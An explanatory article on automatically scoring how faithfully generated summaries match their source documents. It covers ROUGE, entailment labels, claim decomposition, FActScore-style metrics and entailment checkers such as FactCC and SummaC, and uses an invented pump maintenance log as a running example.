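# Scoring the factuality of generated summaries against their source, and how the scoring fails

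## What does it mean to score a summary against its source?

In automatic summarisation, a program writes a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. People now use language models to summarise news articles, research papers, meetings and medical records. Many of them read the summary instead of the original, so they can't easily notice when it is wrong. Researchers in factuality evaluation try to measure such errors automatically. One approach splits the summary into separate statements and checks each against the original text. The score is the share of statements that the original supports. This approach doesn't need a reference summary for comparison, so it also works on documents that nobody has summarised before.

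The source record is the document or documents being summarized. A claim is one statement from the summary that a reader can check on its own. Faithfulness means that the summary agrees with its source record, whether or not the record is true.

Suppose that a maintenance log (an invented one) reads as follows:

> 3 March. 14:10, pump stopped. Ruiz replaced the seal. 16:00, pump restarted. Cause not established. Second inspection planned for 10 March.

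A model's summary of the log contains six claims: the pump stopped on 3 March; Ruiz replaced the seal; the pump was down for just under two hours; the second inspection is set for 12 March; the pump is ten years old; and a worn seal caused the stoppage. A person with the log can tell that it supports some of these claims and not others, but it is difficult to get a program to do the same.

### Word overlap with a reference summary

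For a long time, the usual method compared a model's summary with a reference summary written by a person, not with the source document. A program counted how much wording the two summaries shared. The best-known metric of this kind is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which dates from the early 2000s. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes its main variants. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both summaries. Recall is the count divided by the length of the reference, precision is the count divided by the length of the model's summary, and the usual score, F1, is their harmonic mean.

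Scoring summaries by their overlap with human-written references was reasonable. People had to write the references only once and could then score any number of systems with almost no extra work. Many early systems also built their summaries by copying whole sentences out of the document. Such a system could pick the wrong sentences but had little opportunity to invent anything, and overlap with a good reference is a fair test of how well it picked.

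ROUGE-1 is a poor test of factual accuracy because it measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. For example, the reference summary of a pump log might contain the sentence "the second inspection is set for 10 March". A false version that changes the date to 12 March matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.88. A correct paraphrase, "a repeat check follows on 10 March", shares only "10" and "March" with the reference and scores 0.27.

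Real summaries can also score well on ROUGE while misstating their source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary described "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as already elected mayor. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 38.4 that the best system tested averaged over 500 articles. An accurate summary of the same article scored 66.7, but a reader couldn't tell from the 45.7 alone that the other summary had the name, party and result wrong.

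A reference also covers only part of the source. If it leaves out Ruiz, ROUGE penalises "Ruiz replaced the seal", which is in the log, in the same way as "the pump is ten years old", which is made up, because both are words that the reference lacks.

Counting the words a summary shares with its source, instead of with a reference summary, can still miss factual errors. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three factual errors into human-written summaries of BBC articles and scored the results against the article. When the errors did not involve names or other entities, the average ROUGE-1 score rose from 10.61 for the untouched summaries to 10.92 with three errors. ROUGE-L also rose, while ROUGE-2 fell very slightly. These changes are tiny, but a usable measure of factuality should drop clearly. In their example, a sentence about Scotland's renewable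 energy output, swapping "increased" and "decreased" reverses the meaning but leaves ROUGE-L unchanged.

Word overlap also correlates weakly with human judgements of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unfaithful passages in 2,500 summaries, 500 of them the human-written references. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the annotators' verdicts was 0.197, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ordering. A score from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.431. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected judgements on 2,250 summaries and found a correlation of 0.14 for ROUGE-1 after adjusting for differences between systems and datasets. The best metric in their comparison reached only 0.27 on the same measure. ROUGE-L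 did respond to material from outside the article, presumably because invented words find no match. It did not help with errors about who did what, or when, because a summary can make these by combining familiar words in the wrong way.

Reference summaries can also be flawed. In the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues used, 76.9% of the human-written summaries contained something that the article did not support. This happens because each reference is the journalist's introductory sentence, separated from the rest of the article, and it often includes a name or year that the remaining text doesn't repeat. A system that scores well by matching such references has learned to add unsupported details. Other datasets may be better, but even sound references differ, and *References Matter* (2025) found that ROUGE can rank the same models differently depending on which references it uses. Sung,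 Kandula and colleagues (2026) add in *SAUCE* that readers want different things from a summary, and that each change in what they want requires a new reference.

Related evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have used a low ROUGE score as a sign that an answer is wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with human judgments on 200 answers. The rule caught nearly all the wrong answers, but about 60% of the answers it flagged were correct. Its agreement with people was 0.142, against 0.723 for a language model that graded the answers by meaning. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods conflicted, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary answers.

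People still use ROUGE, mostly because it takes little effort to run. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study of medical summaries, used a variant of it after concluding that having clinicians assess the summaries would take too much time and too many experts.

### Three labels for a claim

The alternative is to read the claim and the source record together and check whether the claim follows from the record. Much of the recent research takes this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) surveys more than 40 studies from 2020 to 2025 on evaluating faithfulness.

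The central notion is entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement has to be true whenever the text is. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write this in logical notation, with D for the document, s for a sentence of the summary, ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not". Leaving aside a class that they reserve for outside knowledge, their definitions come down to three cases:

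- Supported: D ⊨ s. The record states the claim or gives enough to conclude it.
- Contradicted: D ⊨ ¬s. The record says something that cannot be true if the claim is true.
- Unsupported: neither holds. The record does not establish the claim and does not rule it out.

These correspond to the three outputs of a standard entailment model: entailment, contradiction and neutral. One of Ding and colleagues' examples of contradiction comes from an article about a mixed martial arts title fight, in which José Aldo is about to defend his belt for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The summary sentence attributes the eighth defence to McGregor, even though every name and number in it appears in the article.

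The pump summary comes out like this:

| Claim | What the log contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The pump stopped on 3 March | The same statement | Supported |
| Ruiz replaced the seal | The same statement | Supported |
| It was down for just under two hours | Stop at 14:10, restart at 16:00 | Supported |
| The second inspection is set for 12 March | An inspection planned for 10 March | Contradicted |
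| The pump is ten years old | Nothing about age | Unsupported |
| A worn seal caused the stoppage | Seal replaced; cause not established | Disputable |

The third claim needs a subtraction, since the log gives no duration, but the answer is clearly an hour and fifty minutes. The sixth is harder to label. Under a strict reading of the definitions it is unsupported, because a worn seal may well have been the cause, though nobody had established that. Someone else could reasonably call it contradicted, because the summary presents as settled what the log explicitly leaves open. A lenient reader might even accept it, since the pump ran again once Ruiz had changed the seal. Human annotators also disagree over claims like this one.

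Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for anything the source does not support, and divides hallucinations differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. This division is based on where the words came from, and it does not match the division between contradicted and unsupported claims. For example, one summary of the Goldsmith article called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, but they object only that the article does not confirm the claim.

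### Faithful is not the same as true

All three labels describe how a claim relates to the record, regardless of whether the claim is true. The claim about the pump's age is unsupported even if the pump is ten years old, and the claim that Ruiz replaced the seal is supported even if the log is wrong and someone else did it.

A true statement can count against a summary if the source doesn't support it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The model's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was correct but not in the article. The paper also classifies 2,838 entities (names, dates, numbers and the like) from 800 summaries by one model. Of these, 55 garbled something in the article and 862 were additions. Among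 the additions, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm online.

Maynez and colleagues got a much worse result. Of their best system's summaries, 73.1% were unfaithful, and only 7.8% of all its summaries were unfaithful but true. The two studies tested different systems and also counted differently. Maynez and colleagues counted a whole summary as false if it contained one false word, while Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. Neither result suggests that a reader can safely trust a detail that isn't in the source.

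Researchers disagree about whether a summary should be marked down for adding a true statement that its source lacks. Maynez and colleagues argue that it should not be if the addition makes the summary better, and they note that people routinely use background knowledge when they write summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues treat the article as the whole "world" that the summary has to match. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, also counts a correct statement as unfaithful if the source lacks it. This stricter convention penalises some helpful context, but the checker needs only the source. Checking for truth means searching outside the source and deciding which other sources to believe.

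The opposite case is a false statement that the summary copies accurately. In 2026 a BBC journalist named Germain published a blog post ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The post put Germain first and based the ranking on a championship that does not exist. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claims within a day, though Anthropic's Claude was not. If the blog post is the source, "Germain came first" is a supported claim, and a summary made up of such claims would get full marks for faithfulness.

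### Measuring the checker

A language model prompted to assign the labels is called a judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes the full prompt for one. The judge receives the source document and a single sentence from the summary. It must answer 1 if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 if it doesn't or if the judge is in doubt. These binary labels are enough to compute a score, but they don't distinguish claims the source contradicts, such as a wrong date, from claims it neither supports nor contradicts, such as an invented age.

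A judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a contradicted or unsupported claim that it labels supported, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it labels contradicted or unsupported. For example, a judge would commit a false acceptance if it labeled the claim about the inspection on 12 March supported, and would raise a false alarm if it rejected "just under two hours" because no duration appears in the log.

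Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when most claims are supported. If 95 of 100 claims are supported, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but detects none of the five unsupported claims. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of supported claims judged correctly and the share of unsupported claims judged correctly. The judge that approves everything gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as coin-flipping gets on average. The judge that made two mistakes on the pump summary gets (2/3 + 1/2) / 2, or about 0.58, with the disputable claim left out.

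Sung and colleagues' test of an entailment model shows why the two kinds of error need separate figures. The model had to decide whether statements followed from transcripts of telephone conversations, and it counted a statement as supported if its entailment score passed 0.9. It rejected 7.8% of the statements that did follow (false alarms) and accepted 60.3% of those that did not (false acceptances), which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.66. For example, it accepted a speaker's remark that "he" plays on the television show *Murphy Brown* as support for the statement that the speaker plays on it. Raising the threshold to 0.98 cut false acceptances to 38.6% but increased false alarms to 15%. These figures are rough, since Sung and colleagues found questionable labels in the dataset. They kept the threshold at 0.9 because they cared more about recognising support where it exists. Someone looking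 for invented facts would have more reason to choose 0.98.

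## How is a summary split into claims and turned into a score?

A summary is running text, so a program has to find the claims in it before a judge can label any of them. Suppose that the model's summary of the pump log reads:

> The ten-year-old pump stopped on 3 March because of a worn seal. Ruiz replaced it, and it was down for just under two hours. The second inspection is set for 12 March. The plant should keep a spare seal in stock.

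Researchers call the splitting step decomposition and the whole approach "decompose-then-verify". Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it makes sense on its own. The table shows the pump summary at each step. Pipelines differ in the order of the steps, and some combine several steps in one prompt.

| Step | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The summary | Seven statements, among them "Ruiz replaced it" |
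| Rewrite to stand alone | Each statement and the text around it | "Ruiz replaced the seal" |
| Filter | Seven statements | Six claims, without the advice about a spare seal |
| Find evidence | Each claim and the log | The log entries that bear on the claim |
| Give a verdict | Each claim and its evidence | Three supported, one contradicted, two unsupported |
| Combine | Six labels | One score |

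The disputable claim about the worn seal counts as unsupported here.

### From text to verdicts

A language model usually splits the summary into claims, and the prompt can be short. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) check answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts the answers cite. They ask the model for atomic facts, each of which should be "a single, standalone piece of information" and "independently verifiable".

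The model needs the neighbouring text to rewrite "Ruiz replaced it", especially since the next "it" in the same sentence means the pump. Kartáč and colleagues supply everything in the answer since the last heading. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, supply two sentences on either side and the user's question. Their model first picks out the checkable part of a sentence and rewrites it to stand alone. It then lists the relations that have to survive, such as cause or attribution, before splitting the sentence. The list matters in the pump example because splitting the first sentence into "the pump stopped" and "a seal was worn" would lose the claim that one caused the other.

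The filter removes statements that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) includes detailed rules for this in its prompt. For example, the model should drop the word "innovative" from "The innovative Company X released Product Y" and keep the rest. If the text attributes an opinion to someone, the model should keep the fact that this person holds it.

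That exception matters for summaries because a sentence of advice may report what the source recommends. If readers would take the spare-seal sentence that way, it contains a seventh claim, "the log recommends keeping a spare seal", which the log doesn't support. Kartáč and colleagues don't filter out unverifiable statements, because these are rare in their answers and they worry that a filter would sometimes discard a medical claim that needed checking.

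The pump's whole log fits in the prompt, so finding evidence is trivial. With a longer record, a search program picks out passages for each claim, and a supported claim can look unsupported if the search misses the relevant passage. An entailment model or a judge then gives a verdict on each claim. Kartáč and colleagues tell their judge to return "true" if the claim "can be found or reasonably inferred from any source", and "false" if it "contradicts sources or cannot be verified". The judge checks all the claims from one segment in a single call and adds a short reason for each verdict.

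### Combining the labels

Suppose that a summary has n claims, and let vᵢ be 1 if claim i is supported and 0 if it is contradicted or unsupported. The two basic scores are:

- Support rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n
- Strict rule = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

The support rate is the share of claims that the source supports. The strict score is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. The pump summary has three supported claims out of six, so its support rate is 0.5 and its strict score is 0. If a lenient judge accepted the claim about the worn seal, the support rate would rise to 0.67 and the strict score would stay at 0. If the advice about the spare seal counted as a seventh claim, the support rate would be 3/7, or 0.43.

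The strict rule is much harder for long summaries to meet. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a summary with 20 claims passes only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flags 5% of supported claims would reject nearly two thirds of faithful 20-claim summaries. The rule makes sense where one wrong statement would spoil the whole text, but it needs a very accurate judge.

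Neither formula separates contradicted claims from unsupported ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a version of the strict rule that does. A text counts as contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, unsupported if none is contradicted but at least one is unsupported, and supported otherwise. The pump summary would count as contradicted because of the inspection date.

### Should every claim count the same?

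In the support rate, a wrong inspection date costs as much as a wrong age for the pump, although only the date is likely to make somebody miss an inspection. Kartáč and colleagues therefore weight each claim by the harm that could follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Their scale runs from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). A drug dose gets a 5, and the name of a statistical test gets a 1. With wᵢ for the harm rating, the score is:

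Weighted score = (w₁ᵖv₁ + … + wₙᵖvₙ) / (w₁ᵖ + … + wₙᵖ), with p = 2.426

They chose this exponent so that, if all five ratings are equally common, the claims rated 5 carry half the total weight. For the pump, suppose a maintenance manager rates the false cause 5, the inspection date 4 and the other four claims 2. The score drops from 0.5 to 0.16 because most of the weight is now on claims that the log doesn't support.

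Such ratings are hard to agree on. Veterinary experts agreed less on harm (0.46) than on whether the excerpts supported a claim (0.62), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A claim's importance can also depend on the claims around it. In the annotation guidelines, "The maximum dose tested was 8 mg/kg" is rated 1 on its own but 4 if the answer also states that no dose caused adverse effects, because a vet would then read 8 mg/kg as a safe limit.

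The benefit of weighting claims by harm is unclear. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge, the weighted score of a segment had a correlation of 0.760 with the experts' weighted score. Leaving out the harm ratings gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.770. The ratings helped only when Kartáč and colleagues added up the harm ratings of unsupported claims without dividing by the total. In that case, they raised the correlation from 0.666 to 0.740. Dividing by the total removes the amount of harm from the score, so a segment whose only claim is unsupported scores 0 whether that claim is a drug dose or the name of a statistical test. Harm ratings therefore seem more useful for flagging dangerous claims than for adjusting an average.

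### FActScore and its successors

Min and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later methods with *FActScore*. They had language models write biographies, split these into atomic facts and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of ChatGPT's facts, so its score was 58%. Because checking by hand was expensive, they also built an automatic version, and its estimates of the score were off by less than 2%. They ran it on 6,500 texts from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 with human checkers.

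The FActScore of one text is its support rate, and a model's score is the average support rate over the prompts it answers. The knowledge source can be any body of text, so replacing Wikipedia with the source record gives a faithfulness score for summaries.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could reasonably dispute whether a fact is supported, every fact matters equally, and the knowledge source doesn't contradict itself. The worn seal violates the first assumption, and the inspection date violates the second. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that the score measures precision but not recall, so a model can score well by writing little or declining to answer.

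*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that earlier metrics treat every statement as checkable, which suits biographies but not most other texts. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as time and place. VeriScore's claims are therefore often longer than FActScore's.

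VeriScore also adds a kind of recall. Let S be the number of supported claims and K the number expected in a text of this type. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that K is the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in the domain. Precision is the support rate, recall is S/K up to a maximum of 1, and the final score is their harmonic mean. If K were 4 for pump summaries, ours would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.75 and a final score of 0.6. Including recall penalises very short texts, but a summary can reach K with trivial claims and still leave out the main point.

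Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argued in *Molecular Facts* that the smallest possible claims are the wrong unit because they often lack the context needed to interpret them. A "molecular fact" should make sense on its own while adding as little as possible. If a log covers several pumps, "Ruiz replaced the seal" may be too vague, but "Ruiz replaced the seal on the pump that stopped on 3 March" identifies the pump. "Ruiz replaced the worn seal on the ten-year-old pump that stopped on 3 March" adds too much, since a judge could reject a correct claim about Ruiz because of an error about the seal's condition or the pump's age, which belong in separate claims.

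In *DnDScore* (2024), adding enough context to each claim for it to stand alone raised the FActScore by almost 13%, with no change in the texts or the number of claims. Presumably the judge had rejected many of the original claims because it couldn't tell what they referred to. The paper finds that rewriting the claims isn't enough by itself, and its method shows the judge both the short claim and the version with context.

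*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a method that labels a sentence ambiguous instead of guessing when the surrounding text doesn't settle which of its plausible readings is right. The paper also proposes three tests for any method of splitting text into claims: the original text should entail each claim, the claims together should cover everything checkable in the text, and no claim should lack context that would change its verdict. Claimify passed the entailment test on 99% of its claims, level with one competitor and ahead of the others, and had the best coverage.

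### How splitting goes wrong

A splitter can change a sentence's meaning by dropping a qualifier. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger use a judge to look for such changes, and its prompt includes several examples. "The software update could potentially fix the bug" must not become "The software update fixes the bug", and "Most restaurants are closed on Sundays" must not lose its "most". These errors make a careful summary look overconfident, so the factuality judge rejects claims the summary never made.

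Their prompt allows a claim to lose a date or a place, so "Alice played for Team B" is an acceptable extract from "Alice played for Team B in 2008". Dropping the date hides the mistake if the date is wrong, though it seems harmless otherwise. For example, a splitter might extract "a second inspection is planned" from the pump summary. The log supports that claim, so the support rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

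If a claim contains an unresolved pronoun or a phrase like "the study", the judge has to guess what it refers to. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also look for less obvious cases, such as "other conferences" in a claim that no longer mentions the conferences it excludes, or "higher" in a claim that doesn't say higher than what.

Splitting a list can produce claims that the summary didn't make. Suppose another log records that Ruiz replaced the seal and Chen replaced the filter, and the summary says that Ruiz and Chen replaced the seal and the filter. The summary is fair, but a splitter that pairs each person with each part creates four claims, two of which the log doesn't support. Some lists shouldn't be split at all. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example of a water molecule, which is composed of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Splitting that list produces the false claim "a water molecule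 is composed of two hydrogen atoms". A list of a car's features can be split, because a claim such as "the car features built-in GPS" doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

The splitter can also miss claims, which then go unchecked. If it overlooked "ten-year-old" because it is only an adjective, the pump summary would score 3/5, or 0.6. Kartáč and colleagues cite earlier work on medical answers in which VeriScore often left claims out, while FActScore produced many that were redundant, incomplete or invented. Redundant claims also distort the score, because a fact repeated in two claims counts twice.

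The most awkward error is when the splitter silently corrects a mistake in the text while copying it. This may happen because language models have learned many facts and tend to write correct sentences. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes the correct date, 18 December 1949, the judge marks the claim as correct and the text gets credit for a fact it got wrong. If the prompt includes the source record, the splitter could also correct mistakes about details found only in that record, which is a good reason to leave the record out.

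*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends comparing each claim with the sentence it came from and deleting it if the sentence doesn't support it. This removes claims that the splitter invented or corrected, but it doesn't restore the summary's original mistakes to the list. If a splitter corrected 12 March to 10 March in the pump summary, the support rate would be 0.67 without the check and 0.6 with it, when it should be 0.5. A coverage test is also needed to detect that the claim about 12 March is missing.

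Recent models seem to make these errors rarely, at least on short passages. Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 randomly chosen segments by hand, most about one sentence long, and found problems in 11 (9%). Five had slight changes of meaning, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved reference and one yielded uninformative claims. They found no invented or omitted claims, though a sample of 120 could easily miss errors that occur in up to about 2.5% of segments.

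They then corrected the 11 cases and reran the rest of the pipeline. The scores of those segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 segments. The change is negligible for an average over many texts but matters more for a single short summary, since three of the segments moved by more than 0.1.

### Small claims or complete ones

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger illustrate the choice between small and complete claims with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". VeriScore keeps it as one claim, so if only the year is wrong, the whole claim fails and the population figure gets no credit. RefChecker, which writes every claim as a subject, a relation and an object, splits it into three. This allows partial credit, but the claims can be clumsy ("France's population of 64.5 million", "recorded in", "2026"), and the claim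 that France has 64.5 million people, without the year, could be wrong for another year.

TriQua is meant to avoid the choice. It stores a core statement (France has a population of 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The judge is given the statement with its qualifiers and marks the parts that are wrong. Each part counts separately, so if only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3.

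Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared the three methods on 200 long answers by GPT-4 on varied subjects. They used the same model, Qwen3.5, to split the answers into claims for every method. A judge then decided whether the original text entailed each claim and whether the claim was self-contained.

| Method | Claims extracted | Entailed by the text | Self-contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
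| VeriScore | 10,686 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.5% | 95.4% |

VeriScore's claims are the easiest to understand on their own, but it sometimes makes them so by adding context that the text doesn't contain. TriQua adds less context but leaves more references unresolved. RefChecker does worst on both measures and extracts only half as many claims, so it may also miss a lot, although the comparison didn't test coverage. Qwen3.5 judged claims it had extracted itself, so its scores might be too high, but a judge from another model family ranked the methods in the same order. On simple biographies, all three methods scored above 97% on both measures.

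These differences have little effect on the final score. On 157 biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 0.082 on average, RefChecker's by 0.085 and VeriScore's by 0.090. Counting each TriQua fact as a whole, with no partial credit, increased the error to 0.092. The human labels were for atomic facts, which favors methods that count small units. Claim size therefore seems less important for ordinary factual prose than the literature's attention to it suggests, though it matters more for abstract or heavily qualified text.

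### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

Researchers can test this by giving a checker a statement whole and then in pieces, usually combining the results for the pieces with the strict rule. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) used entailment models to compare units from whole documents down to parts of sentences, and found that finer splitting was not always better. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on small specialised checkers, but it cost two to four times as much as checking statements whole.

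Newer models give a similar result. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested short claims that came with their evidence. The largest version of Qwen3.5 reached an F1 score of 86.2 when it judged claims whole, compared with 85.9 when they were split with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With a smaller version of the model, judging claims whole led by four points. Splitting scored lower mainly because it rejected more supported claims, since one wrongly rejected piece causes the whole claim to be rejected. Some of these rejections may have been right, as a manual check of 50 errors found many flawed or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

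*CREDENCE* reports the opposite. Its 8-billion-parameter checker did better with splitting on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where most claims are already simple, and by 25.8 on SciFact, a set of complex scientific claims. The paper describes combining the pieces by majority vote in one place and by a version of the strict rule in another. These can give opposite verdicts, so the larger figure deserves some caution. It is still plausible that splitting helps a small model, which may overlook one wrong detail in a dense scientific sentence but catch it when the detail stands alone.

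But breaking claims into parts doesn't always help small models. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models with 4 to 9 billion parameters break each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and find evidence for each part. This lowered accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, Gemma2-9B on FEVER, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid slots, which separate each part from the claim that gave it meaning. Having the model reconsider its verdict against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

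Claim size also matters. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers do not perform best on the smallest claims, and trained a small model to decide how far to split for a given checker. Magomere and colleagues compared this method, called DyDecomp, with others across six test settings. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and an F1 score of 65.5. DyDecomp produced 1.7 claims and scored about the same. VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims and scored 69.8, while Magomere and colleagues' own trained splitter produced 8.1 and scored 71.8. The methods that produced the most and fewest claims therefore scored lower than the two in between, but DyDecomp ran on different models, so the number of claims is not the only explanation.

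*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) may explain why the results conflict. It finds that splitting helps when each piece has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the pieces are reliable. When all the pieces share the same broad evidence, or the verdicts are noisy, splitting can make no difference or do harm. It also helps little when a strong judge checks a simple sentence against a short source. Splitting is still necessary for calculating a support rate and for showing readers which statement is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to split the summary into fairly complete claims and show the judge the original sentence alongside each one.

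### One summary, several scores

Checked against the same log, the same pump summary scores 0.5 if the unit is the claim and 0.33 if the unit is the sentence. The sentence-level score is lower because only one of the summary's three factual sentences is fully supported.

People and programs often divide the same text differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually extracted more. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* ran several splitters on the same biographies and got a different average FActScore from each. A higher score does not necessarily mean a better splitter, because a splitter that omits or corrects false claims also raises the score.

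*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects comparisons between systems. It scored human summaries and those of five recent models with four pipelines, including FActScore and VeriScore, using GPT-5.4 for every step. Human summaries scored higher than the models' on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, but none of the models ranked first among the five on all four. The models' scores were often so close that another splitter could easily reverse their order. On one dataset, their averages over the pipelines ranged only from 0.771 to 0.789 when the source document was the sole evidence.

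The choice of evidence can have a larger effect. On lay summaries of research papers, human-written summaries scored 0.689 when checked against the source alone, below the models' average of 0.741, because the writers had added background that the papers didn't contain. When the pipelines could also use web pages as evidence, the human scores rose to about the level of the other datasets.

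## What kinds of program decide whether the source supports a claim?

Once a summary is split into pieces, a program compares each piece with the source and decides whether the source supports it. The earliest programs used entailment models or question answering. Small models trained specifically for this task came next, and language-model judges now do much of the checking. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list graph-based methods, which represent a text as a network of relations. An early related method extracted subject-relation-object triples from the summary and the source and compared them. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) write in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that it couldn't handle negation or synonyms.

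### Entailment models

The entailment models of 2019 did badly at checking summaries, even though the task resembles ordinary entailment. They were trained on pairs of single sentences, whereas a news article has dozens of sentences. Kryściński and colleagues trained a model on a standard set of such pairs and tested it on sentences from news summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above chance.

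FactCC takes the whole article and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Too few real summaries had labels, so about a million training examples were generated by rule. Each began as a random sentence from an article. A faithful example was the sentence itself or a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back. An unfaithful one had a name, number or pronoun swapped, or a "not" added or removed. Random words were also repeated or deleted to imitate the noise in real summaries. FactCC reached 74.2% on 503 hand-labelled sentences.

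Rules can only produce the errors that somebody thought of. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but can't easily turn into a rule. FactCC also transferred poorly to other data. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested it on six datasets, and it scored 75.9% on its own test set but only 57.6% on the BBC summaries of Maynez and colleagues.

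Laban and colleagues returned to ordinary entailment models, arguing that earlier attempts had failed because the texts were too long. In their example, a model that received a whole article and a whole summary gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence. Their method, SummaC, compares single sentences instead. It builds a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence, and fills each cell with the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence. The simple version takes the maximum of each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and then averages the maxima.

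Here is the calculation for two entries from the pump log and three summary sentences, with invented probabilities:

| | The pump stopped at 14:10 | The pump is ten years old | It was down for just under two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10, pump stopped | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 16:00, pump restarted | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Score = (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.36

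The low score is right for the pump's age but wrong for the downtime, which the log does support, though the model can detect this only if it sees both entries together. The true support rate is 0.67. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for summary sentences that combine several source sentences. They tried comparing each summary sentence with blocks of two neighbouring source sentences, which raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. That wouldn't help here, because the entry about the seal comes between the two times.

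Taking the maximum also lets one wrong probability get an unsupported sentence accepted. A second version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 ranges and learns how much weight to give each range. This version averaged 74.4% over the six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the version that takes the maximum and 62.8% for FactCC. It was slower than FactCC because it compares every pair of sentences, processing 433 articles a minute on one graphics card to FactCC's 13,900.

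The matrix may matter less than Laban and colleagues suggest. With an entailment model trained on one standard dataset, the simple version scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. Training the model on a newer dataset as well raised both scores to 72.1%. Better training data made splitting the source unnecessary, at least for news articles, and was also the main reason later checkers improved.

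### Question answering

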